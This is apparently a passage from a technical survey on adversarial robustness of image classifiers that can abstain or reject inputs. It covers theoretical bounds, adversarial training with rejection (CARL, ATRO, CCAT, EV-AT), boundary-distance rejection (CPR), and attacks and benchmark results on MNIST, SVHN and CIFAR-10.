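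The guarantees are weaker when no classifier is perfect. Suppose the best one has an error rate of η on both the training source and the adversary's inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee that the rate of accepted errors and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Nobody has found a network with an error rate close to 1% on inputs that an adversary chooses.

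Both algorithms also assume a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset. Kalai and Kanade note that this is computationally intractable even for many simple types of classifier. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers that works for any training and test distributions, but the algorithm must obtain labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) removes the need for these labels by restricting the training distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn a sequence of actions by imitation. None of these results covers standard image classifiers.

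### Injected inputs, one at a time

Many systems have to handle each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting with a stream of T inputs. In each round, the adversary either lets through a clean input from a fixed distribution or injects any input it chooses. The system answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but it never learns which inputs the adversary injected. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only if the input was clean.

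The injected inputs also become training data, so the adversary attacks training and testing at once. These are clean-label attacks, in which the adversary chooses the injected inputs but their labels are always correct.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above some unknown threshold. If the system has seen a negative at 0.4 and a positive at 0.6, it can answer everywhere except between them. By abstaining there, it never makes a mistake. It abstains on a new clean input only if that input is closer to the threshold than all earlier clean inputs on its side. For the nth clean input, the chance of this is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the system wrongly abstains at most about 28 times on average. Injected inputs can't raise this bound because they can only narrow the gap. If the system couldn't abstain, an adversary who always picks a point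 inside the gap could force a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds.

Waiting for certainty fails for slightly richer types of classifier. If the positive inputs form an interval of unknown position, and the system has seen only negatives, any new input might lie in a tiny positive interval, so the system would always abstain. Goel and colleagues let it make some mistakes, as long as it learns enough from each. For every new input, the algorithm calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were positive and if it were negative. It measures uncertainty as the probability that the remaining classifiers could label k fresh clean inputs in every possible combination. If both labels would leave at least 60% of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least 40%.

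This calculation requires the exact distribution of clean inputs. The table shows how the guarantees change without it. The bounds omit constant factors. The operator chooses α between 0 and 1 (at most 1/3 in the third row) to trade mistakes against wrong abstentions.

| Clean distribution | Type of classifier | Mistakes | Wrong abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any with VC dimension d | d² log T | d |
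| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | T^α | T^(1−α) log T |
| Unknown, injections fixed in advance | Any with VC dimension d | T^(3α) | d² T^(1−α) (log T)^(5/3) |
| Unknown | Linear, p features | T^α · p log(2pT) | T^(1−α) + p² log p · (log T)² |
| Unknown, arbitrary labels | Linear, p features | √(T^(1+α) · p log(2pT)) more than the best linear classifier | T^(1−α) + p² log p · (log T)² |

The first two rows come from Goel and colleagues. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in their proofs and extends the threshold example to randomly flipped labels.

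Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that even with VC dimension 1, the expected number of errors can be of order √T when the system doesn't know the distribution, compared with log T when it does. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own set of about √T possible inputs, exactly one of them positive. The inputs in one block are clean, but the system can't tell which block it is. Abstaining therefore adds about 1/√T errors per round on average. Answering "negative" adds about as many until the positive input has appeared, and what the system learns in one block doesn't help in the next. Over T rounds, either choice leads to about √T errors.

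They also proved an upper bound of about T^(2/3) errors for linear classifiers with two features. Earlier work had shown that clean-label attacks can defeat every method that learns such classifiers without abstaining. In that work the attacker could use many injected examples to spoil a single prediction, whereas here spoiling one prediction adds only one error to the total.

The third row is from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), the first paper to cover every type of classifier with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Its result assumes that the adversary chooses all injections in advance. Yu and Blanchard also proved a similar result against an adversary who reacts to the system's answers, but only for some types of classifier, including linear ones. Whether it holds for every type with a finite VC dimension is an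 open question.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) improved the bound for linear classifiers and removed the assumption that labels are correct. The algorithm surrounds each classifier with a pair of functions. One is positive wherever the classifier is positive, and the other is negative wherever the classifier is negative. The pair answers where its functions agree and abstains where they differ, so it never makes a mistake that its classifier would not make, whatever the labels. The algorithm runs many pairs at once and shifts weight away from those that make mistakes. The guarantees extend to neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1, although most modern networks use other units.

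For networks of realistic size, the bound on wrong abstentions is uninformative unless the stream is very long. With a linear classifier on 512 features, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and a stream of a million inputs, the second term of the bound is about 300 million, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't drop below the number of inputs until the stream is several hundred million inputs long. The number of pairs also grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could run the algorithm at that size.

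Another obstacle is that a deployed image classifier rarely learns the correct label after each answer. Yu and Blanchard, and also Montasser, have versions that need labels only for the inputs the system answers, but nobody reviews those inputs. The inputs on which it abstains go to a person, who has to handle the injected ones too, even though the theory does not penalize abstaining on them.

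## Adversarial training with rejection

Adversarial training is still the main practical defense for image classifiers against small perturbations. It teaches a network to give the true label on every perturbed image. The goal is easier for a network that can reject inputs, because it may either label a perturbed image correctly or reject it.

Researchers have pursued this goal in two ways. Some train the decision to reject together with the classifier, using an extra output or a second function. Others keep the ordinary confidence threshold and train the classifier so that its confidence is more reliable under attack.

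### An extra class for rejection

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, gave a CIFAR-10 network an eleventh class, "abstain". Their method is called Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). On clean images it uses ordinary cross-entropy, so the network pays for abstaining. On perturbed images it uses a loss that is low if either the true class y or the abstain class a has a high probability. They tried two such losses:

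ℓ₁ = −log(p_y + p_a)

ℓ₂ = (−log p_y) · (−log p_a)

Suppose the network gives a perturbed image a probability of 0.05 for the true class, 0.90 for "abstain" and 0.05 for a wrong class. The cross-entropy is 3.0, but ℓ₁ is 0.05 and ℓ₂ is 0.32. A factor λ sets how much the perturbed images count relative to the clean ones.

The training attack has to find an image that the network misclassifies instead of rejecting. Directly maximizing ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ often failed because the gradients gave no useful direction. Laidlaw and Feizi instead maximized the gap between the largest wrong logit and the larger of the true and abstain logits. A network trained only against this attack was weak against a variant that starts by attacking the true label alone, so they chose between the two at random. They also had to shrink the attack's steps as it went on, because it could otherwise jump over a narrow strip of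 wrong answers between the true-label and abstain regions.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under the worst of six attacks at 8/255, for networks trained with ℓ₁. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Training | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted errors under attack | Robust error with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, never rejects | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
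| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 to 58.9 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 to 65.8 |
| CARL, λ = 2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 41.8 to 61.4 |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 45.7 to 59.2 |

With λ = 4, CARL removed almost three-quarters of the accepted errors, but it also rejected 45% of the clean images. The last column adds these rejections to the accepted errors. It gives a range because an adversary can turn some of the rejected clean images into accepted errors, and the published figures don't show how many. Rejected inputs are easy to attack, so the true values are probably nearer the lower ends. Even at the lower end, CARL with λ = 4 would be only about five points better than a network that never rejects.

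As a useful side effect of CARL, the networks rejected at least 99.7% of pure-noise images when λ was 1 or more, although their training included none.

### A price for every rejection

Kato and colleagues' method, ATRO, trains two functions, f and r, for a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the system rejects x if r(x) ≤ 0. As in Chow's rule, an accepted error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The adversary looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, so it gains c by forcing a rejection, whereas CARL's adversary gains nothing by doing so.

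A count of errors and rejections has no useful gradient, so ATRO minimizes a surrogate, a function that is never smaller than the true loss and is easier to minimize:

max( 1 + (α/2)·(r(x) − y·f(x)), c·(1 − β·r(x)), 0 )

Here α and β are positive constants. The first term is at least 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer, and the second is at least c when it rejects. For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and c = 0.3, and an adversary has pushed y·f(x) down to −1. If r(x) = 1, the system accepts the error and the surrogate loss is 3. Lowering r(x) to −1.3 makes the system reject and reduces the loss to about 0.7. Training therefore pushes r down wherever an attack can make f wrong. Kato and colleagues calculate the adversary's best perturbation exactly for linear models and search for it with PGD for neural networks.

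In one experiment, networks classified CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or other classes, with c = 0.3. Under PGD at 8/255, a network with a reject option but no adversarial training had an error of 32.7%, and the ATRO network had 16.7%. On clean images, their errors were 3.8% and 4.0%, respectively.

This is weak evidence that the rejector helped. The ATRO network rejected only 3.8% of the attacked images, slightly fewer than the other network, and the experiment had no adversarially trained network without a rejector for comparison. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show airplanes, so a classifier that always predicted "not an airplane" would have a 10% error under any attack.

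An experiment with simpler models shows that a strong enough attack can defeat the classifier and the rejector together. On a small dataset, Kato and colleagues trained with perturbations of 0.001 and c = 0.2. Under an attack of 0.01, the model had an error of 13.1% and rejected 15.1% of inputs, while a version without adversarial training had an error of 49.2% and rejected nothing. Under an attack of 0.1, both models had an error of 55.3% and rejected nothing.

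### Choosing among experts

A system that rejects an input often passes it to another person or model, and it may have several to choose from. In learning to defer, a rejector assigns each input either to the main model or to one of several experts. The loss is the penalty for mistakes by the chosen model or expert, plus a penalty for consulting an expert. If there is only one expert, who never errs, and the penalty for consulting them is c, this loss is the same as ATRO's.

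Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which the model and experts are fixed and only the rejector is trained. They describe an untargeted attack, which makes the rejector choose any agent other than the best one, and a targeted attack, which sends inputs to an agent the attacker chooses. An attacker could profit from forced rejections by sending cases to a specialist who earns a fee for each one and shares it with the attacker.

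Montreuil and colleagues' defense, SARD, trains the rejector on the worst-case loss and allows the adversary a separate perturbation for each agent. Like ATRO, it minimizes a surrogate loss. They proved that this surrogate is consistent, which means roughly that a rejector close to minimizing it is also close to minimizing the worst-case loss. They report that SARD resisted their attacks in classification, regression and combined tasks, whereas existing systems were highly vulnerable. However, consistency is a property of the training objective, so it doesn't certify any particular decision, and the lowest achievable loss may still be high.

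The formulation also applies the perturbation only to the rejector's input and calculates every agent's cost on the clean input, on the grounds that each agent can have its own defense. This leaves out part of the threat, because in a deployed system the altered image would reach the main model too. An adversary who wants an accepted error has to make the rejector accept the input and the model misclassify it, and a rejector trained only on clean-input costs may not protect against this.

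### Estimating the probability of the true class

Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, start from the true confidence, which is the probability that the network gives the true class. Nobody can compute this score in practice, but it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones among inputs whose ordinary confidence, the probability given to the predicted class, is above 1/2. If the answer is right, the two confidences are equal, so the true confidence is also above 1/2. If the answer is wrong, the true class gets at most the remaining probability, which is below 1/2.

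Without the label, the system has to estimate the true confidence. Pang and colleagues add a small network that outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1, and define

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

The product of A(x) and the classifier's ordinary confidence, the probability it gives its predicted class, is trained on perturbed images to match the true confidence, the probability it gives the correct class. The ideal A(x) is therefore 1 when the prediction is right, and the true confidence divided by the ordinary confidence when it is wrong.

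Their theorem concerns two coupled scores, ordinary and rectified confidence. If A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, then among inputs with an ordinary confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), every correct prediction has a rectified confidence above 1/2 and every wrong one has a rectified confidence below 1/2. The result also holds under a similar bound on the ratio of A(x) to its ideal value.

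For example, if ξ = 0.5, the ordinary confidence must exceed 0.667. Suppose that two answers, one right and one wrong, both have a confidence of 0.7. For the right answer, A is at least 0.75, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.525. For the wrong answer, the true class has a probability of at most 0.3, so the ideal A is at most 0.43. The actual A is then at most 0.68, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.475.

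The theorem would solve the problem if its condition held under attack. But an operator can't check the condition without the true label, and an adversary can search for images where A is far too high. Pang and colleagues estimate that reaching ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes, so perhaps 70% to 90% of CIFAR images would meet the condition. They expect the share that meets it under every perturbation within the budget to be similar to the accuracy of certified classifiers, which is far lower.

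The measured gain from rectified confidence was small. The main experiments used rectified confidence alone, with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correct predictions. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 53.6% of all images correctly. Rejecting by ordinary confidence raised its accuracy on accepted images to 57.2%, and rejecting by the true confidence would have raised it to 88.8%. Rectified confidence gave 58.4%, so the extra network added 1.2 points of a possible 31.6. Even that gain may come from the training rather than the new score, since the same training with ordinary confidence as the score gave 58.5%.

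Pang and colleagues also tested five adaptive attacks that targeted the label and the rejector together, and their method outperformed the baselines. In another test, fooling both the classifier and the rejector required a perturbation 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. But an attack counted as successful only if the score exceeded the median on the training set. A threshold that high would reject about half of the training images, so an ordinary threshold would be easier to pass.

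### Teaching confidence to fall

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), from Stutz and colleagues, needs no rejector. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, CCAT runs the confidence-maximizing attack and trains the network toward a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ(δ) · (true label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

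λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

The weight λ is 1 for a clean image and 0 for a perturbation that uses the full budget. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes λ fall quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target probability of the true class is 64% for a perturbation of 5% of the budget, 41% at 10%, 20% at 20%, and almost exactly 10% from 50% onward.

They expected this behavior to carry over to attacks not used in training. Adversarial training teaches the network to give high confidence right up to the edge of the perturbation budget and sets no target beyond it. A network trained to give low confidence at the edge may continue to do so further out, or under other kinds of perturbation.

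CCAT also avoids a conflict that lowers clean accuracy in adversarial training. Suppose there are only two inputs, 0 and ε, with different labels, and 0 occurs 30% of the time. The adversary can turn each input into the other, so adversarial training teaches the network both labels at both points. The network then does best by giving both inputs the more common label, with an error of 30%. CCAT's target for a perturbation of size ε is an even split between the two labels, which doesn't favor the wrong one, so the network can still classify both inputs correctly. On CIFAR-10, the clean error without rejection was 10.1% for CCAT, 16.6% for adversarial training that also used batches of half clean and half adversarial examples, and 8.3% for ordinary training.

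But the steep decay also makes it easy to force rejections. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold that rejected 1% of correctly classified images was about 0.6. The target falls below 0.6 once the perturbation exceeds 5.7% of the 0.03 budget. That is less than half a color step, so the method trains the network to reject an image after an adversarial change of a single step. This helps explain why the MNIST network in Chen and colleagues' tests rejected almost every image after a tiny perturbation.

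### Results on seen and unseen attacks

The table shows the confidence-thresholded robust error, in percent, with thresholds set by the 1% rule. Both methods used only ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03 in training. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ0 distance counts the changes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
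|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (seen in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 74.4 | 23.0 | 73.6 | 3.5 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT was slightly worse against the attack seen in training but much better against most of the others. Doubling the ℓ∞ budget defeated both methods. Stutz and colleagues also tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Its error on the seen attack was only 43.5%, but its network had over ten times as many weights as CCAT's. Under the ℓ2 attack, TRADES had an error of 70.9%, compared with 52.2% for CCAT.

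### Why many restarts mattered

The 39.1% on SVHN combines 84 attack runs, the best two of which gave only 23.6% and 13.7% on their own. Against adversarial training, a single run gave 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%.

CCAT's training probably causes this difference. The training target is almost uniform over most of the perturbation budget, so the confidence is nearly flat there and its gradient does little to guide an attack. A random starting point usually lies in this flat region, because at least one of the 3,072 color values will almost certainly start close to the limit. The best run started from the unperturbed image, where the confidence still changes steeply. Different runs also succeed on different images, so together they find far more errors than any single run.

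Stutz and colleagues took the need for restarts as a sign that CCAT is harder to break. But the other 83 runs added 15.5 points to the best single run, so a better attack might add more.

Chen and colleagues later ran stronger attacks on CCAT and measured a total robust loss of 0.723 on CIFAR-10 and 0.547 on SVHN. Their setup differed in using a budget of 8/255, about 5% larger than 0.03, and in counting rejections as errors, though only for clean images.

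On CIFAR-10, the second difference could explain the whole rise from 0.684 to 0.723, because the original figures imply that CCAT rejected about 4.6% of clean images. On SVHN, CCAT rejected only about 2%, far too few to explain the rise from 0.391 to 0.547. The loss of 0.547 is even higher than the 0.531 that Stutz and colleagues measured at twice their usual budget. The most likely explanation is that their 84 runs missed many errors, although differences between the networks may also have contributed.

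### Comparison with a plain threshold

In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold had a loss of 0.500, well below CCAT's 0.723. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the other methods. The table shows each method's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images, in percent, again with thresholds that reject at most 5% of correct answers. The first three columns use 100-step PGD. The last uses an attack that tries several wrong classes as targets. Pang and colleagues report no plain-threshold result for that attack.

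| Method | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Several targets, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 57.3 | 34.8 | 69.1 | – |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 58.2 | 35.3 | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| CARL | 51.7 | 30.4 | 66.0 | 46.2 |
| ATRO | 36.0 | 21.4 | 41.5 | 32.5 |
| CCAT | 51.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 | 34.2 |

At the standard budget of 8/255, the plain threshold beat CARL, ATRO and CCAT. CCAT was the best method at 16/255, where its tendency to lose confidence should help most, but a better attack at 8/255 cut its accuracy from 51.7% to 34.2%. All of these attacks targeted only the label, so the figures may overstate every method's performance. ATRO may also have done worse because the test used ten classes, while Kato and colleagues had designed it for two.

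### Keeping the evidence stable

Sournac and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to CCAT. Their method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), trains the network to give almost the same output before and after an attack.

For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence, and α_c is that amount plus one. The α_c define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. On average it gives class c the probability α_c/S, where S is the sum of all the α's and measures the total strength of the evidence. With two classes, α = (2, 2) and α = (200, 200) both give each class a probability of 1/2, but the first reflects little evidence and the second reflects strong evidence for both classes.

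The system rejects an input if the entropy of the average probabilities is too high. This score depends only on the averages, so it treats (2, 2) and (200, 200) alike, but the total strength does matter during training.

EV-AT trains with two losses. The first, computed on clean images, rewards evidence for the true class and penalizes evidence for the others. For the second, PGD searches for the perturbation within the budget that changes the evidence most, and the loss penalizes that change. It measures the change in η_c = log α_c rather than in α_c itself. On the raw scale, an increase from 2 to 12 is as large as one from 1,000 to 1,010, although the first changes the prediction substantially and the second hardly affects it. On the log scale, the first increase is about 180 times as large.

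The η's behave like logits, because applying softmax to them gives the average probabilities α_c/S. Sournac and colleagues proved that if no η_c changes by more than ρ, the total strength changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 cannot fall below about 0.74. If the entropy also starts far enough from the threshold, the decision to accept or reject stays the same. But the training encourages a small ρ without guaranteeing one for new images.

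In their ablations on CIFAR-10, comparing the α's directly raised AUGRC from 6.67 to 10.26. (AUGRC values here and below are percentages, averaged over clean and attacked images unless stated otherwise.) Part of EV-AT's success comes from adversarial weight perturbation, an older technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Without it, AUGRC was 8.21. With ordinary cross-entropy instead of the evidence loss on clean images, AUGRC was 7.88.

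### Accuracy under attack and the ranking of errors

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other adversarial training methods, using the same architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds for each method. IKL-AT, which uses a modified measure of the difference between clean and perturbed predictions, was one of the methods that improved accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of errors. On CIFAR-10 with the simplest augmentation, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.2%, compared with 51.6% for standard adversarial training. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.814 compared with 0.868 on clean images and 0.932 compared with 0.975 under attack. Averaged over all four augmentations, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training but a worse AUGRC, 8.00 compared with 7.85.

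Under AutoAttack, at a selective risk of 5%, EV-AT could accept more images than three strong baselines, which could accept only 18% to 26%. Of the three, TRADES with weight perturbation did best, IKL-AT came second, and a version of TRADES that also uses evidence did worst.

Averaged over the augmentations, EV-AT reduced AUGRC from 7.68, the best result among the baselines, to 6.52. It also raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 70.3% to 71.8%. According to the AUGRC formula, about 0.8 of the 1.16-point reduction comes from better ranking and the rest from fewer errors. However, on CIFAR-100 with the simplest augmentation, IKL-AT had a better AUGRC than EV-AT, 17.5 compared with 18.0.

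### Attacks that leave the rejection rule alone

EV-AT trains against perturbations that distort the evidence, but Sournac and colleagues did not test it against attacks of that kind. They used PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack, and neither the paper nor its supplement describes any of these as targeting the entropy score. The results show how well EV-AT ranks errors when the adversary only wants to change the label. An adversary who knows the rejection rule would also lower the entropy of wrong answers, and could raise the entropy of right ones, much as ACE manipulates softmax confidence. EV-AT's training may help it resist such an attack better than its rivals, but the experiments don't establish that.

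AutoAttack is an especially lenient test of a ranking. For EV-AT with the simplest augmentation, AUROC was 0.857 on clean images and 0.970 under AutoAttack, so the attack appeared to improve the ranking. The probable cause, as Pang and colleagues point out, is that AutoAttack returns a perturbed image only if the perturbation changed the label, and otherwise returns the original. Correctly classified images therefore keep their original confidence, while many misclassified images have only just crossed a decision boundary. In Pang and colleagues' own experiments, rejection raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3% under AutoAttack, but only to about 58% under PGD, which perturbs every image.

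The supplement to the EV-AT paper shows a similar pattern. For standard adversarial training with one of the augmentations, AUGRC on attacked images alone was 12.2 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under 100-step PGD, although PGD reduces accuracy less. When all methods used the same entropy score, EV-AT's AUGRC under PGD was only slightly better than that of TRADES with weight perturbation, at 13.14 compared with 13.41 for one augmentation and 13.16 compared with 13.28 for another. Most of EV-AT's advantage as a selective classifier in this comparison came from clean images, where the corresponding figures were 2.85 compared with 3.57 and 3.00 compared with 3.90.

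## Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

A confidence score comes from the network's output at a single point, and an adversary who can raise that output gets a wrong answer accepted. An alternative is to reject any input closer to the decision boundary than a fixed rejection radius, since a small change to such an input could change the predicted label.

For a linear classifier with two classes, rejecting by confidence and rejecting by distance from the boundary are equivalent, because confidence depends only on the size of the logit, which is proportional to that distance. In a deep network, the logits change quickly in some places and slowly in others, so an image can have 99% confidence and still be one color step away from a different label. But a distance is not a probability, as *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out, so Chow's rule can't convert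 the cost of an error into a radius.

The rule works only if the base classifier is already fairly robust. Laidlaw and Feizi, who tested an early version, reasoned that most clean images are far from a robust classifier's boundary, while most adversarial examples only just cross it. An ordinary network's boundary is within a few color steps of almost every image, so any radius large enough to help would reject nearly all inputs.

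### What the rule guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved a bound on how badly the rule can do. Take any two-class classifier that never rejects, and reject every input within γε of its decision boundary, where γ is between 0 and 1. As before, s(α) is the share of inputs for which an adversary can either force a rejection with a perturbation of up to αε or get an error accepted with one of up to ε. Their Theorem 1 states that s(α) is at most the base classifier's standard robust error at the budget

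ε′ = max{(α + γ)ε, (1 − γ)ε}

The proof shows that whenever the adversary beats the selective classifier, an adversary with budget ε′ could also beat the base classifier. Suppose first that the adversary forces a rejection by moving an input at most αε. The new point is within γε of the boundary, so the clean input is within (α + γ)ε of it. Either the base classifier already misclassifies the clean input, or a perturbation of that size changes its prediction.

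Suppose the adversary finds a point x″ within ε of the clean input that the rejecting classifier accepts and mislabels. As in Tramèr's proof, the base classifier must give the same wrong label to every point within γε of x″, and one of those points is at most (1 − γ)ε from the clean input.

With α = 0 and γ = ½, this is Tramèr's classifier-to-detector theorem. Chen and colleagues also constructed simple data on which no selective classifier can beat the bound for the best choice of γ.

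To illustrate the theorem, suppose that the base classifier labels every clean input correctly and that every input is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary, which is 6 color steps for a budget of ε = 8/255. The system rejects inputs within ε/4, or 2 steps, of the boundary. A perturbation of up to 4 steps leaves the input at least 2 steps from the boundary on the correct side, so the system still answers correctly. A larger perturbation can push the input across the boundary, but by at most 2 steps, so the system rejects it. The system therefore never accepts an input that the base classifier gets wrong. Without rejection, the base classifier would have a robust error of 100% if all the inputs were 7 steps from the boundary.

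### What a larger radius gives up

The table shows what happens to inputs at different distances from a flat decision boundary when the budget is 8/255. Distances are in color steps, and the base classifier again makes no mistakes on clean inputs.

| Rejection radius | Adversary can get an error accepted | Adversary can only force a rejection | Perturbation needed to force it | Always answered correctly |
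|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 8 | – | – | Beyond 8 |
| 2 | Up to 6 | 6 to 10 | At least 4 | Beyond 10 |
| 4 | Up to 4 | 4 to 12 | Any size | Beyond 12 |

A radius of 2 steps protects inputs that lie 6 to 8 steps from the boundary, but it lets an adversary force the system to reject inputs 8 to 10 steps away, which the base classifier would have classified correctly under every allowed perturbation. The system also rejects inputs within 2 steps of the boundary even without an attack. A radius above half the budget worsens even the robust error with rejection, because the system then rejects more clean inputs than it protects.

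Laidlaw and Feizi measured how many answers on clean CIFAR-10 images a classifier loses by rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. Their attack was 100-step PGD at 8/255. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Rejection radius | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
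| 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |

With a radius of 8/255, the system answers 49.7% of clean images correctly, close to the 49.1% that the base classifier gets right under attack. It rejects nearly all the clean images that the base classifier gets right but would get wrong under attack. Laidlaw and Feizi used the rule as a baseline for CARL, which did somewhat better in their tests. They objected that a single radius for all inputs is inflexible and that finding the distance to the boundary takes a lot of computation.

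### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Nobody can compute the exact distance for a deep network of realistic size, so Laidlaw and Feizi ran an adversarial attack on each input and rejected the input if the attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues developed this idea into a method called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) and were the first to test it systematically with attacks designed against it. For an input x, CPR works as follows:

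1. Record the base classifier's predicted label for x.
2. Starting from x, run PGD for m steps to make that label less likely, staying within the rejection radius. Call the final image T(x).
3. If the base classifier gives T(x) a different label, reject x. Otherwise return the recorded label.

The search has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision. CPR needs no training of its own and works with any base classifier.

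Chen and colleagues used base networks trained with standard adversarial training and with TRADES. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-20 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They set the radius on clean validation images so that CPR rejected about 1% of the correctly classified ones on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of the 0.3 budget. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it was 0.0055, or 1.4 color steps, less than a fifth of the 8/255 budget. CPR's search took 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the others.

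### Attacks designed against CPR

An adversary who wants a rejection has to find a point where x and T(x) get different labels. Chen and colleagues wrote three attacks for this purpose. The simplest lowers the base classifier's confidence at x, since CPR's search will then probably find another label nearby. The second lowers confidence at both x and T(x). The third tries every class in turn and looks for a point where that class is likely at x but unlikely at T(x).

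An adversary who wants an accepted error needs the same wrong label at both points. For each wrong class j, the main attack maximizes

log pⱼ(x) + log pⱼ(T(x))

and keeps the best result. A simpler version maximizes only the first term, on the theory that CPR's search is unlikely to overturn a very confident wrong answer. This simpler attack also works on systems with a confidence threshold. On an SVHN network trained with CCAT, it found an error of 54.7%, compared with 35.9% for the attack of Stutz and colleagues.

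The second term is a problem for the attacker, because PGD needs its gradient. T(x) is the output of a ten- or twenty-step search with no formula that can be differentiated usefully. Each step uses only the sign of a gradient, and a sign stays constant until it suddenly flips. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the search exactly when evaluating the objective, but pretended that T(x) = x when computing how a change in x affects T(x). In effect, they took the gradient at T(x) and applied it to x:

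∇ₓ log pⱼ(T(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ log pⱼ(u) at u = T(x)

This assumes that if x moves slightly, T(x) moves by the same amount. The assumption is reasonable when the radius is small, but it ignores any change in the direction of the search. These attacks are also slow because every step runs CPR's whole search.

Chen and colleagues ran each attack for 200 steps with several restarts and three step sizes, and counted an input as a failure if any attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 with the TRADES network, CPR's robust accuracy with rejection was 61.5% under AutoAttack alone, 57.4% under the confidence attack, 57.2% under the attack with both terms, and 57.1% under all of them together. Adding the second term therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.6 points on MNIST. Perhaps a confident wrong answer nearly always survives the search on CIFAR-10, or the approximate gradient is too poor to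 help.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives the total robust loss for the TRADES networks. "Free" means that rejecting a perturbed input adds no loss, and "ramp" is the linear ramp loss for rejection. The threshold and CPR reject the same share of correctly classified validation images.

| Dataset and budget | Never rejects | Threshold, free | CPR, free | Threshold, ramp | CPR, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
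| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.095 | 0.292 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 1.000 | 0.353 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.409 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
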